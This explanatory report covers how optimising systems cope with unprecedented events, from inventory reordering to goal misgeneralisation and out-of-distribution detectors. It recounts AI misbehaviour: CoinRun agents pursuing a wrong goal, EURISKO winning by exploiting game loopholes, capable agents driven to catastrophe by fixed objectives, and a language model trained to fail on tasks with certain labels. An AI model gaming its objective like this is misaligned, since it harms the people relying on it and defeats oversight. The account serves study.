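# How Optimising Systems Handle Unprecedented Events

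## What counts as an unprecedented event for an optimising system

An optimising system chooses whichever action scores best on a given objective, using what it learned from past data. Shops use such systems to reorder stock, banks to limit losses, and trading firms to buy and sell shares. They tend to work well while the future resembles the data. An unprecedented event is one of a kind that the data do not contain and the objective does not provide for, such as a pandemic for a program trained only on ordinary shopping. Machine-learning researchers mostly treat the problem as one of recognising unfamiliar inputs. Economists began studying it much earlier, by asking which probabilities anyone can estimate. People who study financial markets also worry that many systems reacting sensibly to the same surprise can do damage together.

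### A program that reorders stock

A program that decides how many packs of toilet roll a shop should order has as its objective a number to minimise. In the textbook version, each pack that a customer wanted and could not buy adds a cost *b*, and each pack left over at the end of the day adds a cost *h*. If *b* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1, one more pack on the shelf saves 0.9 if someone buys it and costs 0.1 if nobody does, so adding packs lowers the expected cost until the chance of selling the last one falls to one in ten. The program therefore stocks the amount that demand exceeded on one day in ten in its records. How far demand exceeded that amount on those days does not affect the order.

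Real versions are more elaborate but have the same parts. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that reorders everything the Chinese company Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, across over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba does not use *b* and *h*, because nobody can count the customers who left because a product was sold out. The program's objective instead combines the stockout rate (the share of days that end with the product sold out) and the turnover time (the average time a unit sits in stock). In one round of training, a 1% drop in the stockout rate was worth roughly a two-day drop in turnover time.

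The program is trained on the most recent 90 days of data, and Alibaba aims to retrain it every month and a half. For each product, it takes in 190 numbers covering things like delivery time, season, upcoming promotions and recent social media trends. A neural network uses these to calculate a target stock level. The program subtracts what is already in the warehouse or on its way and orders the rest. If the target is 100 units, with 30 in stock and 20 in transit, it orders 50. Any set of inputs produces an order, even if the inputs make no sense.

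### Familiar data, shifted data and missing data

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data a system learned from. For the shop, it might include many ordinary Tuesdays, a few school holidays and no lockdowns. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system now meets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y. If P(X,Y) is the same in training and in use, there is no shift.

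Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat, which is still a dog. The shop's equivalent is a hot summer with more 35-degree days than the records contain, when the shop sells as much bottled water on each of those days as it always did on a 35-degree day.

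In semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, typically when a new kind of thing appears. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can answer only "cat" or "dog" and receives a picture of an airplane, and observes that such a model "has no hope of reaching a correct label". For the shop, a Tuesday in March with no promotion used to call for an order of forty packs of toilet roll, and in the first week of panic buying it calls for four hundred. Each input may look ordinary that morning, but the relationship between the inputs and the right order has changed.

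Panic buying is a semantic shift under Tamang and colleagues' definition, but Li and colleagues reserve the term for new classes. Researchers also differ on what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) records that some count only new classes, while others include changes of style or context. The broader usage, in which an OOD input is one that comes from a different source or process than the training data, suits a shop better. New classes still call for a different response than changes of style or context. In the driving example of *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a system that encounters its first bicycle has no category for it, whereas at night all its categories still apply but it probably makes more mistakes.

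A rare event differs from one that is absent from the training data. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, without any shift in that distribution. The busiest Saturday of the year is an example, if the records include one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the word "holes" for places where a training set has no data, such as the breeds missing from a collection of dog pictures. An engineer can increase a rare event's influence on a program by giving it extra weight in training, but this doesn't help with a hole because there are no cases to weight.

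An event can also be missing from the data without being new to the world. The shop's older staff may remember the last flood even if the program's data doesn't include it. An event that happens once in ten years has about one chance in forty of falling inside any given 90-day window. An annual festival falls outside three such windows out of four, and when it does, it can influence the program only through other inputs, such as the season and promotion fields or a separate demand forecast.

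### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot, a distinction later writers keep returning to. Measuring a chance requires a group of similar cases. The faces of a die differ in nothing that matters, so the chance of a six follows by arithmetic. An insurer cannot calculate a building's chance of burning this way, but can count how many similar buildings burned in past records. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on an estimate, because the decision is so nearly unique that neither arithmetic nor a useful table of similar cases is available.

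Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone willing to accept a loose enough similarity can form a class of cases and count them. A reordering program does this with every order, without checking whether the cases belong together. Its calendar inputs put a Tuesday during a lockdown in the same class as any other Tuesday. Knight also distinguished a business owner's estimate from the owner's opinion of how far to trust it. A program that outputs only an order quantity gives only the estimate.

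A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, applies the distinction to automated risk control in banks. According to the column, a $200 billion fall in the stock market does little harm because such falls are a known risk. Smaller potential losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) crippled the financial system in 2008, when no one had yet observed what such losses would do. Missing data is unlikely to be the whole explanation for 2008, but the comparison shows that the size of a loss is a poor guide to whether anyone has prepared for it.

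An unknown unknown is a possibility that the designers did not list, so it has no assigned probability. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase famous at a Pentagon briefing in early 2002, which he recounts in *Known and Unknown*. Next week's demand for toilet roll is a known unknown, because the program lacks the number but has a spread of likely values for it. An optimiser weighs each outcome by its probability, so an unlisted disaster adds nothing to the sum, however terrible it would be.

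This differs slightly from Knight's uncertainty, in which someone can name a possibility without knowing its odds. A shop manager in 2019, for example, could have named a pandemic as a possibility without having any idea how likely it was. Knight also allowed for the stranger case discussed here, in a remark about occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

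Designers could program a system to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but in a complex setting they cannot. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from this problem. In the paper's mathematics, "unprecedented events" are events that have never happened before and that the system's own actions would cause. A pandemic, by contrast, would happen whatever a shop's ordering system did. This report covers both kinds of event, but a system's caution about its own actions protects only against the kind those actions cause.

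### Three ways to fail

The simplest way for a program to fail is not to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues, for example, train DeepStock as if delivery times were fixed. If shipments run late unexpectedly, its ordering rule "would proceed all the same". They accept that the resulting orders may be poor, but report that the simplification has worked well in practice.

Panic buying is harder to detect than late shipments because sales records don't show demand after stock runs out. If customers buy all forty packs by ten in the morning, and forty is a normal day's sales, a simpler program would register nothing unusual. Alibaba corrects its training data for this by extrapolating from the time at which stock ran out.

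Reports from early in the pandemic fit the pattern, though they give little detail. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* cites the consulting firm Pactera Edge as saying that a surge of bulk orders broke a client's inventory prediction system. ScienceAlert mentions an online retailer whose system was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling. Neither names the retailer, and both may be describing the same one.

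Even if the program flagged the panic on the first morning and forecast the next day's demand exactly, its objective would still count only empty shelves and slow-moving stock. It would score the same whether one household bought forty packs or forty households bought one each. In a normal week this makes no difference to customers, because everyone who wants toilet roll gets some. In a shortage, who goes without may matter more than anything the objective measures. A human manager would probably limit each customer to two packs. The program chooses only order quantities, and even if it could ration, nothing in its objective would favour doing so. Better data would not fix this, so somebody would have to change the objective or take the decision away from the program.

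The remaining failure can happen even if no single program makes a mistake. Suppose every shop's program detects the surge and doubles its order, which is right for a shop that loses nine times as much from a missing pack as from a spare one. Suppliers cannot double their output overnight, so deliveries arrive late and incomplete. The programs respond to the longer waits with still larger orders, and hospitals and small shops at the back of the queue get nothing. Better detectors could make this worse by triggering the same response everywhere on the same morning.

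Something similar happened in 2020, with people placing the orders. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied reordering at Alibaba. From August 2020 to November 2021, the researchers compared human buyers at Tmall with algorithms whose decisions were final (Chicago Booth, *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*). The human buyers placed larger orders, but their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, attributed this mainly to waiting times, because retailers who order more wait longer when all retailers want more. The more advanced algorithm accounted for the supplier's reaction. For instance, it might estimate that doubling an order would lengthen delivery time by 30 percent and cut the share delivered by 20 percent.

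Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, and the algorithms did best on slow-moving goods, while people kept managing the top sellers. Even so, the result counts against the idea that automation itself causes the damage, which comes from many buyers responding alike, whether they are people or software. The VoxEU column still gives a reason to expect automation to make the problem worse. Firms tend to adopt the same well-regarded models, so their views and aims converge, and this raises systemic risk, the risk that a shared system stops working properly. The Tmall trial took place inside one company, so it could not test whether the algorithm would have done as well if every rival retailer had also been using it.

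### What each kind of evidence can establish

Nobody can draw a proper sample of unprecedented events, so most of the evidence about them is indirect. A mathematical proof can cover events nobody has thought of, which no experiment can do. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently cautious system will never itself cause an unprecedented event within a chosen class, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers choose. The proof assumes that the system's hypotheses include a true description of how the world works, and the system's calculation is in general too large for any computer to carry out.

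Benchmarks score detectors and models on a fixed set of unfamiliar inputs, so researchers can compare methods fairly. But a researcher chose those inputs, so none of them was an unknown unknown to the person who built the test. In experiments with agents, which are programs that take a series of actions, researchers can change one thing at a time to find what causes a failure, but the agents act in environments far smaller than a supply chain.

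Evidence from deployed systems varies widely in quality, and DeepStock's is among the best. Alibaba trained one version on data from July to September 2024 and tested it on February to April 2025. In a live pilot on 10% of imported products, the stockout rate fell by 0.83% and turnover time by 9.53 days, relative to the change in the other 90%. But Alibaba had chosen the pilot products because they were doing badly, and products at a low point often recover somewhat on their own. When it extended the program to nearly everything in April 2025, turnover time was one to two days shorter than in a simulation of the old methods, with no clear difference in stockouts. These figures only measure performance under the conditions of those months. News reports of breakdowns can show that a failure is possible in real service but not how common it is, because systems that keep working don't make the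 news.

Investigators can often use the detailed trading records of a market crash to reconstruct who sold and when. But crashes are rare, and no one can rerun one with the automated traders removed. A modeller can do this many times in a simulation, but the simulated traders follow rules the modeller wrote.

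## Theory: why a fixed objective can miss a new situation

A system can miss a new situation because none of the explanations it considers fits, or because its objective leaves out something that has started to matter. It can also learn the wrong goal from a good objective. In a market, its own decisions can change the behaviour it learned to predict. Theorists have worked out when each of these failures can happen, but not how often it does.

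### A closed list of hypotheses

Suppose the shop's program has two explanations for its sales. Under A, this is a normal week, and under B, it is a school holiday with many families away. The program initially gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01. Then customers buy four hundred packs of toilet roll in a day. Sales that high have a probability of one in a billion under A and one in a trillion under B, since a half-empty town is even less likely to buy so much.

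Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability (its prior) by its likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. It then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

P(A | event) = (0.99 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.99999

The panic has raised the probability of a normal week from 99% to 99.999%. The arithmetic is correct. A gave the event a thousand times more probability than B did, so the odds in A's favour rose from 99:1 to 99,000:1. Both explanations predicted the event terribly, but the update uses only the ratio of their likelihoods, so the result would have been the same if both likelihoods had been a million times smaller.

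The total on the bottom line, about one in a billion, is a warning sign, and an engineer could set an alarm for very small totals. But small totals are common even when nothing is wrong. For example, any particular sequence of thirty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion. Testing whether a total is suspiciously small requires a comparison, and the obvious one is with the probability of the same events under a different explanation, which the program doesn't have.

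The usual reply is to add "something else" to the list. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* follows the philosopher Abner Shimony in calling this the catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. Choosing a prior for it is manageable. Suppose the engineer gives it 0.001 and shrinks A and B slightly to make room. Bayes' rule also needs its likelihood, though, and the probability of selling four hundred packs when neither A nor B is true depends on what is true instead. A pandemic might make such sales quite likely, while a new bus stop outside the shop would hardly matter. The result depends almost entirely on this guess:

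| Probability of the event under "something else" | Resulting probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 50% |
| One in a thousand | 99.9% |

Statisticians argued about this long before machine learning. *G.A. Barnard* (2017), a post on the Error Statistics blog, reproduces an exchange in which Dennis Lindley was content to set aside a small probability ε for a catch-all of other hypotheses and reason as usual about the rest. George Barnard objected that ε "may be anything up to 1" and that probabilities calculated with unspecified alternatives are not comparable from one experiment to the next. In a passage that *G.A. Barnard* (2014) quotes, he still called the catch-all quite workable for anyone who can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. That belief is wrong when an unprecedented event occurs.

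The catch-all can matter even when its prior is very small. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines the idea that anyone who can estimate the prior of "not A" accurately can also estimate its likelihood. The shop example shows that this idea can be badly wrong. Without the catch-all, "not A" just means B, and its likelihood is one in a trillion. Adding the catch-all, with a likelihood of one in a million, raises the prior of "not A" only from 0.01 to 0.011 but makes its likelihood about 90,000 times larger.

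A catch-all is therefore more useful as a trigger for caution than as a forecast. It can prompt the program to stop and call the manager, but it can't help decide how much to order, because "something else" makes no prediction about demand. Cohen and Hutter's proof about cautious systems doesn't solve this problem, since it also holds only if the truth is on the list.

### A feature missing from the objective

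Even if the program recognised the panic, its objective would still ignore who goes without. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this kind of gap with a robot that an engineer, Alice, wants to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she trains its vision system on those and writes an objective that rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot encounters lava, its vision system has no category for it and outputs a meaningless label. The objective gives that label an arbitrary score, so the robot may well drive into the lava.

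Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it. But there was no lava where she tested the robot, so a lava penalty would not have changed how it drove there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should treat the written objective as evidence about the intended one, and should remain uncertain about anything that the test setting could not reveal. They call inferring the intended objective from the written one "inverse reward design", because "reward" is the field's usual word for a score that a system maximises.

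In their model, a route has a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain that it crosses. An objective is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a route's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Let *v* stand for the weights Alice wrote, *w* for a guess at the weights she intended, and φ(*v*) for the average features of the robot's routes in the training world when it follows *v*. A competent designer tends to write a *v* that leads to good behaviour as judged by *w*, so

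P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w*·φ(*v*))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for Alice's skill. At zero she picks an objective at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) / Z(*w*)

Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ(*u*)) over every objective *u* that Alice could have written. It keeps the formula from favouring weights that give every route a high score.

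In these formulas, the weight on lava appears only multiplied by the number of lava squares the robot crossed in training. That number is zero whatever Alice wrote, so the lava weight drops out, and what she wrote doesn't change the probabilities of its possible values.

Being uncertain about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −5, 0 or +5, its average is 0, so a robot that maximises its average score will treat lava as neutral and take the short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the route that does best under the worst weights in the sample. If the sample includes −5, the robot goes around the lava. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. They suspect this is because a small sample may contain no single set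 of weights that is pessimistic about every terrain.

The method was tested in a grid world called Lavaland, by measuring how often the robot touched lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had either a lava sensor whose weight had never been tested in training, or two sets of sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava. With the method, the robot reliably avoided lava in these versions. In the harder versions, it had only 50 raw numbers for each square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's objective was a weighted sum of the raw numbers. But every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some of the lava as "target".

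The classifier problem probably matters well beyond Lavaland. Many deployed systems have an early stage that sorts inputs into known categories and discards the details a later stage would need to recognise something new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their work, assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. If so, asking makes sense. But the method still relies on a closed list of candidates, which must include the intended objective. If Lavaland encoded terrain as colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would capture what Alice wants.

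A shop's records from ordinary weeks don't show how much the owner would mind one household taking forty packs, just as Alice's lava-free tests don't show how much she minds lava. In principle, a program using inverse reward design could treat that question as unsettled and let a manager decide, but only if one of its inputs recorded who bought what.

Alice's robot came across the lava by accident. A more capable system might steer towards situations its designers never considered, because the written objective happens to score them highly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this possibility in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that score only outcomes. They compare a robot that lacks skill with one that has the wrong objective. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot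 that maximises a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and very few of the possible arrangements are good for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent falls below the threshold with virtually any fixed objective of this kind. The exceptions are objectives that contain an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A designer who sends a message of *k* bits can convey at most *k* bits of this information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

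The result depends heavily on the model's conditions, which are that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum, and that nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing to the designer. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most examples of systems exploiting a flawed objective have so far been benign. A reordering program, which can only choose quantities, is far less capable than the agent in the theorem.

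### A goal learned from a coincidence in training

A system with a complete objective can still go wrong if a coincidence in the training data lets it score well by doing something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a flawed objective "goal misspecification" and a wrong lesson drawn from training "goal misgeneralisation".

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10, so the objective was exactly what the researchers wanted.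 But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal could be more dangerous than one that can't do anything sensible there, because the incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

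Either "go right" or "go to the wall" could explain what the agent did. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which supports "go right". But the part of its network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so two parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

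In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected 59.13% of the coins. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected 55.50%, so the trained agent was probably picking up most of its coins by accident. The researchers attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

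The coincidence can also involve quantity rather than position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

More varied training can break the coincidence. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But someone has to notice the coincidence first, and designers rarely know all the ways their data are ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal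 misgeneralisation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few varied examples may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. Real training falls short of the best possible score by some small margin ε, so if α is no bigger than ε, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. In two of the paper's three test environments, ordinary training produced such agents until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, while in the third about 1% was enough to prevent this.

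As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, regret is highest on levels with the cheese somewhere else, so the mouse practises more on those. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of levels. In the cheese maze, the adversarial methods they tried needed only 1% of levels to have the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary training needed 10%.

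"Any mix of levels" means levels from the space the designers specified, so neither the theorem nor the training covers a kind of level that nobody thought to include. When no distinguishing levels came up and the adversary couldn't create any, it had nothing to amplify. The method makes good use of rare levels, but it also needs correct scores on them, so somebody must already know the right behaviour there.

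Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried having an agent work with more than one possible goal. Their proprietary method let the agent explore 50 of the changed levels without reward, then produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a human picked the coin and the agent trained further, it collected 71.70% of the coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. The method resembles inverse reward design. It only partly solves the problem of new situations, because the agent had practised in the new conditions and the coin was already familiar.

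It is hard to predict which coincidence in its training an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to matter more. They trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

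The agents' choices were orderly enough that Brown and Young could give each object a single score and use the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so an agent's latest training may be a poor guide to what it will pursue in unfamiliar surroundings. But a simple model of an agent's whole training history predicted its preferences well, even for types of training the model had not been fitted to.

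Similar failures are possible in language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two invented characters. One answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and the other does the opposite. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. In another version the labels were years, and training on tasks labelled 2025 left the model underperforming on those labelled 2026 and 2027. The researchers planted these flaws deliberately. They showed that a model can succeed in training and fail completely just outside it, but ordinary training may rarely produce such a stark failure.

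### Crises that are rare, differ in detail and change the rules

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, consider what would happen if a government put AI in charge of keeping the financial system stable. They think AI suits routine supervision, where similar events happen every day under written rules. Preventing a systemic crisis is harder, partly because the objective is missing a term, like Alice's lava penalty. The authority wants to minimise f(x) + z, where f(x) is some measure of risk, but it is unaware of z or can't spell it out, so it tells the machine to minimise only f(x). The machine may then reduce f(x) by increasing z.

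In 1981, a program called EURISKO beat human opponents in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of its fleet more manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again the next year by using new loopholes. The game's objective did not include the crews, whom a real admiral would care about.

Designers can sometimes discover a missing term from experience. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that financial crises are too rare to provide enough of it, since a typical country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has one only every 43 years. Pooling the records of all 38 members provides more data, with nearly one crisis a year. But many of those crises struck several countries at once, and pooling them assumes that they are alike, which raises Knight's problem of deciding which cases belong together.

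Crises have causes in common, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets when trust disappears. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, accept this but argue that supervisors have to act on details, which are new each time. In 2008, a crucial detail was how banks had packaged subprime mortgages and which slices they had kept. The data existed before the crisis, but supervisors learned only afterwards which data mattered.

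Danielsson and Uthemann add that the worst crises are unknown unknowns almost by definition, because supervisors would have prevented them otherwise. This is partly a selection effect, since the record contains only the crises that supervisors failed to stop. We can't tell from it how many others an automated supervisor would miss or catch. Also, not everybody was surprised in 2008, since some investors had bet heavily against subprime mortgages.

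Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the system reacts to whoever is managing it, and they explain this with the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Governments tried to exploit the pattern by accepting more inflation in return for more jobs. Firms and workers noticed, and changed how they set prices and negotiated wages. The pattern broke down, leaving inflation without the extra jobs. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, so a relationship learned under one policy may not hold under another.

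The same thing could happen in the shop. Its records might show that most customers buy one pack at a time. If the manager reacts to a shortage by announcing a limit of two, some customers will take the limit as a hint and buy two. A larger sample of ordinary weeks would only make the old habit look more certain. The program needs data from earlier limits or a model of why customers buy. Economists responded to Lucas by building models that represent people's expectations explicitly. A supervisor could in principle learn by trying out different policies, but Daníelsson and colleagues doubt that anyone would let a machine experiment on the financial system, and think the law alone would prevent it.

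Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) conclude that any fixed objective is "inherently vulnerable to unknown-unknowns". An aim like "keep the financial system stable" covers everything but is too vague to optimise. Making it precise means choosing what to measure, and the next crisis may involve something that was left out.

Daníelsson and colleagues agree that human supervisors also miss unknown unknowns. They describe how the US Federal Reserve worried about inflation in the Great Depression while it neglected deflation and failing banks. The economists who trusted the Phillips curve are another example. Daníelsson and colleagues claim only that people are better at responding once a crisis begins, because they can draw on history and theory and can change their objectives along the way. The main example is 1914, when the approach of war set off a huge financial crisis. Authorities that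 had never seen anything like it responded by combining experience from several fields. According to the paper, though, the authorities had also brought the crisis on by trying to shield their markets from foreign shocks.

The 1914 example suggests another reply. If the officials' advantage was broad knowledge, a machine might have it too. In their 2019 paper, Daníelsson and colleagues described AI as unable to reason about events it has not seen, which was reasonable for a system trained only on market prices. A current language model has learned from a vast range of text, including histories of past crises, and recent models do well on some tasks unlike those they trained on. Some of the paper's other claims also quickly became outdated. It said that learning algorithms were nowhere near human level at poker, but by 2022 Daníelsson and colleagues were citing a program that played it successfully.

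Broad knowledge helps more when a system has too few hypotheses than when its objective is too narrow. A language model asked about panic buying can point out that some households will go without. But if its operators tell it to minimise stockouts and turnover time, this knowledge may not affect what it orders unless they also let it depart from those targets. Daníelsson and colleagues accept that a machine might be able to update its objectives as a human official does. The authority would then have to trust it to change them in ways its human operators would want.

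## How out-of-distribution detectors work

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors compute the score from a neural network already trained for another task, usually sorting pictures into classes. This takes little extra compute and leaves the network unchanged. These detectors use only the input, so they can't flag the first morning of panic buying if that morning's inputs still look ordinary.

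### Scores from a classifier's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a class score or logit. The softmax function turns the class scores f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the largest of these probabilities as the detector's score and treated low values as a sign of an unfamiliar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

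The largest probability is a poor measure of how much to trust the answer. The exponential in softmax turns a lead of 6 points into a ratio of about 400 to 1, so one class usually gets nearly all the probability, even when the input is nonsense. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the top digit got an average probability of 91%. The detector can still work because real digits tend to get even higher probabilities, and only the ranking matters.

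Softmax also discards information about how high the scores are overall. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives one picture the class scores (8, 2, 1) and another (3, −3, −4). The exponentials of the first set are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 2,991, so the top probability is 2,981 / 2,991. The exponentials of the second set are about 20.09, 0.05 and 0.02, so the top probability is 20.09 / 20.15. Both fractions are about 0.997 because the second set is the first with 5 subtracted from every score, which divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount.

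Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T × log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

T is a setting called the temperature. When T is 1, the energy is minus the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials.

| Class scores | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | 8.0 | −8.0 |
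| (3, −3, −4) | 0.997 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

High energy marks an input as unfamiliar, so a threshold of −5 would pass the first picture and flag the second. Liu and colleagues give a similar real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network gave a CIFAR-10 picture and a photo of a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

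Unfamiliar inputs often have high energy scores, probably because they contain fewer of the patterns that raise any class score. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that likelier inputs have lower energy because training pushes energy down on the training data. But ordinary training doesn't require unfamiliar inputs to have high energy, because the usual loss depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding 5 to every score for one picture changes its energy but not the loss.

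### Distances from the training data

The shop's reordering program outputs a stock level, so it has no class scores. But a detector can still use the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, which are usually called features. It compares a new input's features with those of the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this for classifiers. They averaged the features of the training inputs in each class *c* to get a centre, μ_c. They also computed a matrix Σ, the covariance, which records how much the features vary within classes and which ones vary together. For a new input with features *z*, the score is

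M(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. Mahalanobis distance measures each gap relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Being 5 away from the centre on the first feature adds (5/10)² = 0.25 to the squared distance, while being 5 away on the second adds 25.

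The formula suits classes that form bell-shaped clouds, all with the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that they did not have this shape. Their own method makes no assumption about it. It rescales every feature list to length 1, measures the distance from the new input to each training input, and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. The score is the *k*-th distance on the list:

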